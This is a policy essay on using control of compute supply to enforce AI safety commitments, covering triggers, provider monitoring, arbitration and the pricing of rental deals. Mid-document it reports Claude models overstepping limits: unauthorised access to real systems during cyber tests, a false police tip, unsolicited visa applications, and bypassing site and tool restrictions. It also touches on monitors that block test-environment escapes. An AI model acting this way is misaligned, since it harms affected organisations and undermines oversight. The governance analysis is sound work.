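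Auditors would find it much harder to tell safety research from capabilities research, since many studies combine both. The project would therefore require companies to publish their code and results, so a company that used its safety chips to make better models would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. But a company may keep its most advanced methods out of the experiments to avoid publishing them, making the safety research less relevant to the models it sells. The project would start with a floor of about 5%, allow approved exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raise the floor to 25% only if the research proved useful.

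The project used its own forecasting model to estimate how the floors would affect AI progress, starting from the point where AI can fully automate software engineering. In the projections, most of the slowdown comes while AI systems are still relatively weak. The project would prefer it later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the systems could help more with safety research. It also modelled a rule that companies may only use models at least nine months old for AI research. That rule gave faster progress than the floors at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. These results depend on the project's assumptions about how quickly AI can speed up its own development, so the timing of the slowdown is probably more reliable than its length.

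Many Americans would object that such a rule lets China win. The project puts the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely, because much Chinese progress comes from learning from American models and algorithms. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if it was about to fall behind. The project also says that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so racing ahead might just give China better models to steal. This is a reasonable case for a temporary slowdown, though not for keeping the floors for many years without China's agreement, if the estimates are right and the government notices in time that the lead is disappearing.

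### Power to block training

Allocation floors hold back every project, including safe ones, whereas a regulator with the power to stop particular projects could leave the others alone. In June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting a federal agency block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities inspect aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would apply only to developers that had used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and also met a test of commercial size. These developers would have to test for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

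*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines legislation that would go further. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training before it produced a dangerous model. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

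Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. This delay suggests that a leading developer can postpone a large training run without ruining itself. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a government order, which might come at a worse moment and last longer.

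A blocking order would bind the developer, so it could work without any change in the supply of chips. A regulator could also send the cloud company a copy of the order, so that if the developer disobeyed, the company could stop the job or at least report that it was still running. If SB 1047 had become law, operators of large clusters would already have the shutdown switch they would need to stop the job.

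The harder problem is deciding how much risk is unacceptable. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. For AI, the project proposes a legal limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Its illustrative limit is roughly 1% a month for each company, which it admits is enormously high. It chose the figure by guessing what the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China. A regulator might have to block every leading developer if the limit were near aviation's, but a 1% limit would mean approving risks that most people would find appalling.

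A limit on risk also depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. The project warns that a hostile government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked, whereas allocation floors are the same for everyone and easier to check. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan under which licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a judge to block it. Requiring a judge's decision protects better against favouritism, but the court would act only once the developer had a product to release. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which combines audits and incident reports with an emergency authority.

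Amodei's outline has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. A large company that asks for regulation may also be suspected of wanting rules its smaller competitors can't afford. Two parts of the outline count against that suspicion. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect AI companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both, although he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. The suspicion still has some force, because Anthropic can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a smaller developer newly subject to the rules.

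### Chips in return for safety laws

Domestic rules don't bind developers in other countries, so some researchers want to use the concentrated chip supply chain to persuade foreign governments to regulate too. In *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024) proposed, as a cautious first step, an international consortium that would keep a register of large computing clusters. The G7 countries would help found it, and every country could join. Owners would report where their machines were, how powerful they were, who else had access and for what purpose. The consortium would use this information to write standards for responsible use. Another body might later manage access to compute and keep unsafe developers from getting enough to do serious damage.

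*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a fuller bargain, loosely inspired by the institutions that govern nuclear technology. Each member country would regulate its own leading AI developers to prevent catastrophes. Countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Members would work together to keep non-members from undercutting the arrangement, partly through export controls on chips and large amounts of cloud computing.

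An international organisation would draft the safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Inspectors from the organisation and from other member countries would check how well each member had done so. A country that failed to comply would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced AI hardware and software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty with a stricter condition, under which a country could not import advanced chips until an international agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI.

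A country might join, collect its chips and then leave. To guard against this, O'Keefe wants benefits that remain useful to members but do little for a country that defects. His list includes cash, help with adapting models to local needs, subsidised access to finished models and reserved capacity for running them. If the machines stay abroad, the supplier can end remote access within minutes, but it can't easily recover chips it has shipped. The recipient will see a drawback, because a country that runs its hospitals on remote AI becomes dependent on whoever controls the data centre. O'Keefe would give recipient countries a leading part in deciding which benefits they get, which might make the offer more attractive but wouldn't remove the dependence.

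The bargain would also be harder to enforce than the nuclear arrangements it is modelled on. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so a cut-off would hurt many people who had nothing to do with the breach. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether countries can verify each other's compliance at an acceptable cost. Governments may also be lenient with their own leading companies, or develop advanced AI themselves. The threat of exclusion works only while the members control the supply of chips, and China is trying to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on them.

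### The American rule on remote access

The United States already uses its position in the chip supply chain to decide who gets compute, though for reasons other than safety. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under an American arms embargo could not buy advanced chips, and most others faced intermediate restrictions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

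In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, rescinded most of the old rule and dealt with a gap in the controls. A company that can't import American chips may still be able to rent them in a third country. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions.

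Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The threshold for significant compute is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer between several sites.

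The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre switches from permitted customers to Chinese ones and passes the threshold, it can need a licence even though the original export was lawful. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future exports, which could cut off their access to new chips.

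This rule contains much of Heim and colleagues' scheme: a regulator, a compute threshold, a need to know who the customer is, and a penalty for the provider. But whether a provider needs a licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A provider would need one to rent 20,000 H100s to Larkfield if Larkfield were a Chinese company with an excellent safety record, but not if it were an American company that had never tested a model. The rule may slow Chinese AI development, but it gives developers in either country no reason to be more careful. A government could use the same licensing system to reward safety if it added a safety standard and found someone to judge whether developers had met it.

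## Who could tell that a safety commitment had been broken?

Both a licensing system that rewarded safety and a private contract would have to specify when a developer had broken its commitments. A trigger is the event or finding that entitles a supplier or regulator to restrict compute. Triggers range from vague ones, such as harm to humanity, to exact ones, such as a number of operations. An exact trigger is easier to apply, but it usually measures something less closely related to the danger people care about.

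### Five possible triggers

Harm to humanity, the trigger in Musk's post, is the vaguest of the five. Suppose again that criminals use Larkfield's model to break into hospital networks. Investigators would have to show how much damage followed and how much of it the criminals could have done with other tools. Someone would then have to decide whether damage to a few hospitals counts as harm to humanity. A judge under public pressure might blame Larkfield for an attack that would have happened anyway, while a more cautious judge might wait for proof as the attacks continued.

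A developer's own safety policy at least gives a judge a text to work from, and some of its promises are easy to check. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and anyone can see whether a report came out on time. Its 14-day wait before using a new model for research is just as precise, but only the company's internal records could show whether it waited. The bigger weakness is that the developer writes the policy. A company can behave badly and still comply if it promised almost nothing, and it may breach its policy over something trivial if it promised a lot. If companies could lose compute for breaching their own policies, they would have good reason to make those policies vaguer.

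Failure to report an incident is a narrower breach, and the evidence is mainly dates: when the incident happened, when the developer found out, and when it told the people entitled to know. The difficulty is deciding when the reporting period starts. If it starts at discovery, a developer that never looks for incidents never has to report any. But starting it at the incident penalizes a developer for searching its old records and disclosing what it finds.

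In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. Had it stopped after the first scan, its public record would have looked better. A rule could require developers to search for incidents as well as report them, but a judge would then have to decide how much searching is enough.

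Where the law requires a licence, a missing one is even easier to detect, because the cloud company can look the customer up in a register. Whoever grants the licences makes the hard judgement about safety instead. The cloud company may cut off a careful developer whose renewal is delayed by the government, and it will keep serving a licensed developer whose model turns out to be dangerous.

The most exact trigger is a measured threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, because the parties can argue only about whether the count is right. But a threshold can catch a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one, so it works better as a reason to start checking a developer than as proof of wrongdoing.

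### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues sort the data available to a provider into levels. Billing records show the chips and hours a customer used, and the customer can hardly falsify them. Measurements across the cluster show power use and traffic between machines. Some providers also record how busy the chips and their memory are inside each machine. The customer's code and data are a level deeper, and providers don't normally look at them.

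The first three levels are probably enough to distinguish a large training run from a large inference service. The two differ in internet traffic, and training at this scale also keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of communication between them. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on measurements from over 3,000 jobs, that could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They doubt that the classifiers would be as accurate in a commercial data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware.

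Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time might not be accurate enough. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which break a rule, and its classifier misjudges 5% of the jobs that break a rule and 5% of those that don't. It will catch nine or ten of the violations and wrongly flag about 50 jobs that follow the rules. The provider would therefore have to ask every flagged customer for an explanation before doing anything else. A customer could also alter its software to make training look like another kind of work, though this would probably slow the training down.

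It is easier to estimate how much compute a customer has used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. If Larkfield's 20,000 chips are Nvidia H100s, each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could perform at most 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the total would be lower. At 34% of peak speed, a figure Heim and colleagues use in one example, it would be about 5.3 × 10²⁵.

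Billing records alone therefore couldn't show whether Larkfield had passed a limit of 10²⁶. Measurements from inside the machines could show that it hadn't. It would be harder to tell whether Larkfield had passed the European threshold of 10²⁵, because it might have trained one large model or six small ones, and the provider would need to tell the jobs apart. A developer could also split one run between several providers, so Heim and colleagues want each provider to estimate how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it has computed. A customer with enough chips for a very large run deserves attention even if it leaves after a few weeks.

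None of these measurements shows which model is running, what data went into it or whether anyone tested it. Confidential computing might eventually help. Recent data-centre chips, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which hides code and data even from the company that operates the machine. Larkfield could load its model and an agreed set of safety tests into this area. The chip would run the tests and sign a statement of the result, and the cloud company could check the signature without seeing the model. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

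*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips might also certify which training techniques a developer used and when it deployed a model. Outside auditors might run sophisticated tests without access to the weights, and encrypted connections between chips could help confirm how many were working together. The paper grew out of a workshop and is largely a research agenda. Its open problems include owners physically tampering with their chips, leaks of trade secrets, and the variety of chips and networks that any method would have to fit. A signed result could also prove only that Larkfield ran the agreed tests, not that its model was free of dangers the tests didn't cover.

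### Misuse by developers, customers and models

People may mean very different things by misuse when they talk about taking compute back. Larkfield itself might do wrong, for instance by releasing a model without running the tests it promised. Its customers might use a properly tested model to commit crimes. Or the model might do harm that neither Larkfield nor any customer asked for.

The case for withdrawing compute is clearest when the developer is at fault, because the developer then loses compute over a decision it made and could have made differently.

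Misuse by customers is different because every large developer will have some criminals among its users, as cloud companies do. If one serious crime were enough to lose compute, no developer of a popular model could keep it. A fairer test is what Larkfield knew and what it did about it. In the hospital example, Larkfield was negligent because it ignored reports for weeks. If it had closed the criminals' accounts within hours and warned the hospitals, there would be little reason to punish it.

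Responsibility is hardest to assign when the model itself acts harmfully. The developer can't disclaim the model's behaviour, because it chooses how to train the model and is usually the only party able to correct it. But other people often set up the conditions in which the model acts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such case, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its normal practice then, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

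Anthropic supplied the model for testing, AISI connected it to the internet, and the model exceeded its instructions. If Anthropic had lost compute over this, other developers would have had a strong reason to withhold their models from government testers. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, an outside partner had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and Claude had been told it had no access. But the faulty set-up doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack.

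A supplier can restrict compute to stop harm or to penalise the developer, and each purpose needs its own test. If a model is breaking into hospital computer systems, a temporary restriction can be right even if the developer did everything it could to prevent this. A lasting loss of compute should depend on fault, judged by whether the developer took reasonable precautions, reported the problem promptly and fixed it. Otherwise, a careful developer would lose as much as a reckless one and have less reason to be careful.

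### A test case: Claude on real websites

The triggers can be tested on a real case, described in Anthropic's report of October 9, 2026, on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic grouped the actions into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

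The report left out the names of the affected organisations, but officials supplied some. In one test, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model had also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had compromised its systems.

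| Trigger | Met in this case? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to humanity | Almost certainly not | The known effects were false forms that officials did not act on |
| Breach of the developer's own policy | Unclear | It depends on what the policy promises about tests on live websites |
| Failure to report | Depends on the clock | Anthropic reported months after the events but soon after finding them |
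| Missing licence | No | No American law required a licence to run these tests |
| Compute threshold | No | Filling in a web form takes a trivial amount of compute |

The reporting trigger comes closest. Anthropic told the White House that it had discovered the incidents in late September, and it notified the police and the State Department on October 7 and 8. The call to the police came 81 days after the false tip, but probably one to three weeks after discovery. That delay would breach a reporting limit of three days from discovery, but not one of 30 days.

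The White House then demanded immediate disclosure from every AI company and called the duty "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that it did not make clear how it would enforce the duty or what the penalties would be. The White House also described the events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, which sounds much graver than Anthropic's account. Under a vague trigger, a judge could rule either way, depending on which description the judge accepted.

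No cloud company could have discovered any of this from its own measurements. A single web form is too small to notice in a data centre's traffic, and even the police had not noticed the tip in their own website's records. The evidence was in Anthropic's transcripts, and the public learned of it because Anthropic checked them and published what it found. If Anthropic had lost its compute because of that disclosure, the next developer to find something similar would hesitate to publish it.

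Claude's customers were not involved, so the fault lies with the model, Anthropic's testing, or both. Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. But Anthropic had also let a model carry out invented tasks on live websites, where submitting a form was a foreseeable result. Fortune reports that Anthropic has since begun changing its training, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it has cut live web access for internal evaluations. On these facts, a supplier could reasonably have demanded proof of the repairs, but taking compute away would have been disproportionate.

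### Who should judge?

The provider could act fastest because it already controls the machines. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers add rules on AI safety to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. But a provider has a commercial interest in the outcome and mostly can't see the evidence. It is better placed to decide narrow questions, such as whether a customer has a licence or has used more chips than it declared.

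A regulator can have powers that no cloud company has, including the power to demand internal records and question employees under penalty. It can also apply one standard to every developer. But it is likely to be slower, and it may have interests of its own. In the October case, the federal government both set the rule and was one of the affected parties. Court review would matter more than usual in such a case.

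Outside auditors have the technical skill to read transcripts and test models, and they can expose problems. AISI published its own account of the Mythos 5 incident in August, before Anthropic had finished its analysis. But AISI had also designed the test that went wrong, so it would have been a poor choice to judge who was to blame. Auditors also depend on developers for access. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one day after the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI. A developer that can choose its examiners, or turn one away, has too much influence over the findings. A compute contract could fix this by naming the auditors in advance and treating a refusal of access as a breach.

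An arbitrator is a private judge whom both parties agree to obey. Arbitration suits contracts between large companies because the parties can choose someone with technical knowledge and keep trade secrets private. But an arbitrator can only interpret the contract. If the contract mentions harm to humanity without defining it, the arbitrator will have to guess what the parties meant. Hospitals, police forces and other outsiders also have no right to be heard, and secrecy would keep other developers from learning what counts as a breach.

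The sensible arrangement is probably for auditors to establish the facts, a regulator to decide breaches of law, an arbitrator to decide breaches of contract, and the provider to carry out the decision. Where no regulator has authority, as with most safety promises in the United States today, an arbitrator assisted by independent auditors seems the best remaining choice. This would cost more than letting the provider decide, but little compared with contracts worth billions of dollars a month.

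### A fair procedure

If a former employee accuses Larkfield of releasing a model without the tests its contract requires, Larkfield should first receive a written notice that states which term it may have broken, what it allegedly did and when. A complaint that its model is "unsafe" would be too vague to answer. The notice should also require Larkfield to preserve its logs, which will contain most of the evidence.

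The auditors would then examine the test records and compare them with the model Larkfield released. Larkfield should see the evidence against it and have time to respond, with exceptions to protect the employee's identity. The auditors shouldn't rely on Larkfield's first account, even if it is honest. Anthropic's July scan missed an incident even though the company wanted to disclose what it had found. Full access doesn't guarantee a correct judgement either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that when automated monitors warned of flawed training environments, the company's own reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

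If the auditors confirm the breach, Larkfield should usually get a chance to repair it before losing compute. It might have 30 days to finish the tests, with the model withdrawn from sale in the meantime. Anthropic's response to the July incidents shows what a repair can involve. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to verify before each test that the environment had no unintended internet connection. An auditor would have to check that such measures work, and check when each incident happened. The false tip and the visa applications all came before Anthropic announced these changes on August 31, so they don't prove that the changes failed.

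A developer that deliberately concealed a breach, or repeated one it had promised to fix, would have a much weaker claim to another chance. It should still be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision. The supplier should normally keep providing compute during the appeal, because a developer gains little from winning if it has already lost its customers.

The 30-day wait shouldn't apply in an emergency, such as Larkfield's model attacking hospitals when Larkfield can't or won't stop it. The provider could restrict compute at once on evidence that serious harm was under way or imminent, preferably with an independent auditor's agreement. Heim and colleagues compare this to a bank holding a suspicious payment while it investigates. The restriction should go no further than the danger requires, and it should lapse after a short period, perhaps 72 hours, unless a regulator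 or arbitrator confirms it. The provider should also have to give its reasons in writing and pay compensation if it acted in bad faith. Without these limits, a provider that wanted its chips back for its own use could call almost anything an emergency.

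## What is a fair price when the supplier can take compute back?

A supplier can profit from its power to withdraw compute even if it never withdraws any. A developer that can't replace its chips quickly may agree to a higher rent to keep them, whether the supplier's stated reason for taking them back would be safety or money. A fair price therefore depends on what similar chips cost elsewhere and how easily each side could leave the deal.

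### What Anthropic agreed to pay per chip

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus from June 2026, gives enough detail to work out an average price. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and an average month has 730 hours:

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.27 per chip-hour

The fee also covers ordinary processors, a very large amount of storage and fast connections between the machines. Anthropic pays for every hour, including hours when a chip sits idle. If it kept the chips busy 70% of the time, each hour of use would cost about $7.53.

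The average covers both old and new chips. The Deep Dive lists three types at Colossus 1, the H100, the H200 and the much faster GB200. If the 220,000 chips there were worth $3 an hour on average, the other 105,000 or so, at Colossus 2, would have to cost about $10 an hour to bring the overall average up to $5.27.

Specialist cloud companies commonly advertised H100s at roughly $2 to $4 an hour in 2025, but those prices were for much smaller orders and predate the shortage of 2026. SpaceX's contract with Google is closer in time and size to its contract with Anthropic. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, or $11.46 per chip-hour, which is more than twice Anthropic's average. Google may be getting newer chips, which would explain much of the difference. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using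 Colossus 1 for its own models because of its mixed chips, ageing network and slow links to other sites. The newer sites have uniform Nvidia Blackwell chips.

Costly short-term compute has also reduced Anthropic's margins. The company spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic blamed short-term compute for most of the fall in its adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15%. The June price was probably normal for a customer in a hurry during a shortage. The October price of $3.1 billion a month is harder to judge without a chip count. At $5.27 per chip per hour, it would rent about 806,000 chips. If Anthropic gets fewer than that, it is paying more per chip, though newer chips could justify the increase.

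The rent looks very high compared with the supplier's costs. Musk told an investment conference in November that SpaceX was getting $50 billion of revenue a year from an investment of $35 billion. If so, the rent would pay for the machines in a little over eight months, before running costs. Musk had a strong reason to impress that audience, but even half that return would show that scarcity determines the price much more than cost does.

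A customer should also pay less for compute that the supplier can take back. At $5.27 an hour, Larkfield's 20,000 chips would cost about $923 million a year. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the supplier ends the contract early, and that finding new chips in a hurry would cost Larkfield $100 million. The expected cost is $20 million a year, so Larkfield should want a discount of at least 2% compared with a contract the supplier can't end. If Larkfield can leave early too, it might accept a smaller discount or even pay extra in return.

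### The hold-up problem

Economists call it hold-up when one party uses the other's dependence to reopen the terms of a deal. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press that a publisher rents for $5,500 a day, when the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can threaten to leave unless the rent falls. The owner is better off accepting anything above $3,500 than losing the publisher, so the publisher can force the rent down by up to $2,000 a day.

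The supplier can also exploit the customer. If the publisher has a newspaper to print tonight and no other press is free, the press owner can demand more. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson used the term "fundamental transformation" for the way a deal that begins with many bidders can turn into one between two parties who each have few alternatives. Anthropic could choose among suppliers before it signed with SpaceX, but once its subscribers rely on Colossus, it may need months to find a replacement.

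*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) explains why it matters who owns an asset. No contract can cover every future event, so the parties will have to bargain again, and the owner can then exclude the other party from using the asset. A party that expects to lose part of the gains in that bargaining will invest less at the start. For instance, a developer might spend less on adapting its software to a supplier's machines.

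The evidence for hold-up is mixed. Klein and colleagues' best-known case was General Motors' purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body, but Ronald Coase and other economists later found little sign in the records that Fisher had exploited General Motors. Coal contracts provide better evidence. Paul Joskow found in 1987 that power stations and coal mines signed longer contracts when they depended more on each other, as the theory predicts.

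Many developers can use the same Nvidia chips, unlike a press built for one customer. Anthropic depends on its supplier mainly because finding hundreds of thousands of available chips elsewhere takes time. Hold-up is therefore a serious danger only when chips are scarce.

The worst effect for safety may be that developers are discouraged from reporting incidents. If a developer reports a serious incident during a shortage, its supplier has a respectable reason to threaten withdrawal and could then offer to continue at a higher price, leaving the developer worse off than if it had kept quiet.

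### Palihapitiya's prediction and Musk's reply

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said on the *All-In* podcast on November 8, 2026, that if compute became scarce, SpaceX could cancel its agreement with Anthropic and sign a new one at two or three times the price. Anthropic, he said, would have almost no choice but to accept. He called this "the kingmaking move", according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese report. His prediction assumed that newly elected Democratic governors would end tax breaks for data centres and slow their construction. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had campaigned to pause approvals of new data centres.

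Musk replied on X that the arrangement carries risk for both sides. He said SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap, and that neither side should complain about the outcome.

Musk is right that both companies have the same right to leave, but its value to each depends on the market and on timing. SpaceX can leave before much of Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives. Of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in commitments, Cape Fear Advisors count about $214 billion that can be cancelled or that depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. If lenders or state governments delay the projects behind those commitments, SpaceX's position improves.

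However, Palihapitiya probably exaggerated the price SpaceX could get. Twice the October rent would be $6.2 billion a month, and three times would be $9.3 billion. Anthropic's entire revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. Its revenue is growing fast, so Anthropic might be able to pay double by the spring, but hardly for long.

Anthropic could also refuse to pay and, if it lost SpaceX's chips, move some of its research machines over to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. Moving machines would slow the development of its next models, so Anthropic should be willing to pay SpaceX up to the value of the lost research. This could still be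 a large increase on the October rent. A smaller developer without spare research capacity would be in a much weaker position.

### Would a supplier give up the rent?

A threat to withdraw compute for safety reasons only influences a developer that believes it. A supplier that cares only about its own costs will withdraw if

expected cost of continuing > current rent − rent from a replacement customer

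The left-hand side includes lawsuits, damage to the supplier's reputation and the chance of new regulation. The right-hand side is what the supplier loses by taking the compute back. At a rent of $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would lose $310 million a month if it could rent the chips out again at 90% of that price, and $1.55 billion a month if it could get only 50%.

Suppose SpaceX believed there was a 1% chance each month that Claude would cause a disaster. The last column shows how much that disaster would have to cost SpaceX itself to make withdrawal worthwhile.

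| Replacement rent | Monthly effect of withdrawing | Cost to SpaceX that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 110% of current rent | Gain of $0.31 billion | None needed |
| 90% | Loss of $0.31 billion | $31 billion |
| 50% | Loss of $1.55 billion | $155 billion |
| No new customer | Loss of $3.1 billion | $310 billion |

Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* put SpaceX's expected value at about $1.75 trillion when the company was preparing to sell shares. A loss of $31 billion would be less than 2% of that, and a scandal could easily do as much damage to the share price. A loss of $155 billion would be about 9%, and a scandal could do that much damage too, but this is much less likely. The threat is therefore fairly believable if SpaceX can rent out the chips again at 90%, and much less so at 50%.

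The table leaves out the time it takes to find a new customer. Two months without one would cost $6.2 billion, the same as a 10% discount over 20 months. SpaceX might also have to reassure its other customers. If Google got 10% off because SpaceX now looked unreliable, that would cost SpaceX another $92 million a month.

A bigger problem is that a supplier doesn't bear most of the harm a model does. If an attack on hospitals did $300 billion of damage and SpaceX's share of the cost was 5%, SpaceX would lose $15 billion. At a 1% monthly chance, that is an expected loss of $150 million a month, which would not justify giving up even a tenth of the rent. The expected cost to society would be $3 billion a month, almost the whole rent. A supplier that considers only its own losses will therefore often keep supplying a model it ought to stop.

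Musk might give up revenue on principle. SpaceX told investors that he would hold about 82% of the votes after the share sale, so other shareholders couldn't stop him. This makes the threat to take compute back more believable, but it's also harder to predict whether he would carry it out, since that depends on one person's opinion of Claude.

Withdrawal costs SpaceX least when compute is scarce, because other developers are waiting for chips and a replacement customer may even pay more than the old one. But that's also when SpaceX has the strongest commercial reasons to withdraw, either to raise the rent or to use the chips itself. Anthropic and the public would find it hard to tell whether it was acting for safety or for profit. In a glut, people would have less reason to doubt SpaceX's motives, but withdrawal would cost it so much that it might do nothing, even though Claude would be no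 less dangerous than in a shortage.

SpaceX's next step would provide some evidence of its motive. If it offered to restore supply at the old price once Anthropic had fixed the problem, safety would be a plausible motive. If it offered the same chips back at double the price while the problem remained unfixed, the motive would almost certainly be money.

### How much SpaceX depends on the rent

SpaceX would be near the top of the table if it could redeploy the capacity as easily as it told the SEC in a June letter, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. But the rent has since risen to $3.1 billion a month, and to replace that, SpaceX would need new business worth more than three times the Google contract.

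In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk wrote that SpaceX would be happy to take the compute back, but that he expected the opposite to happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports Musk's claim that Google wants to rent more. Both statements come from the seller, and Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027.

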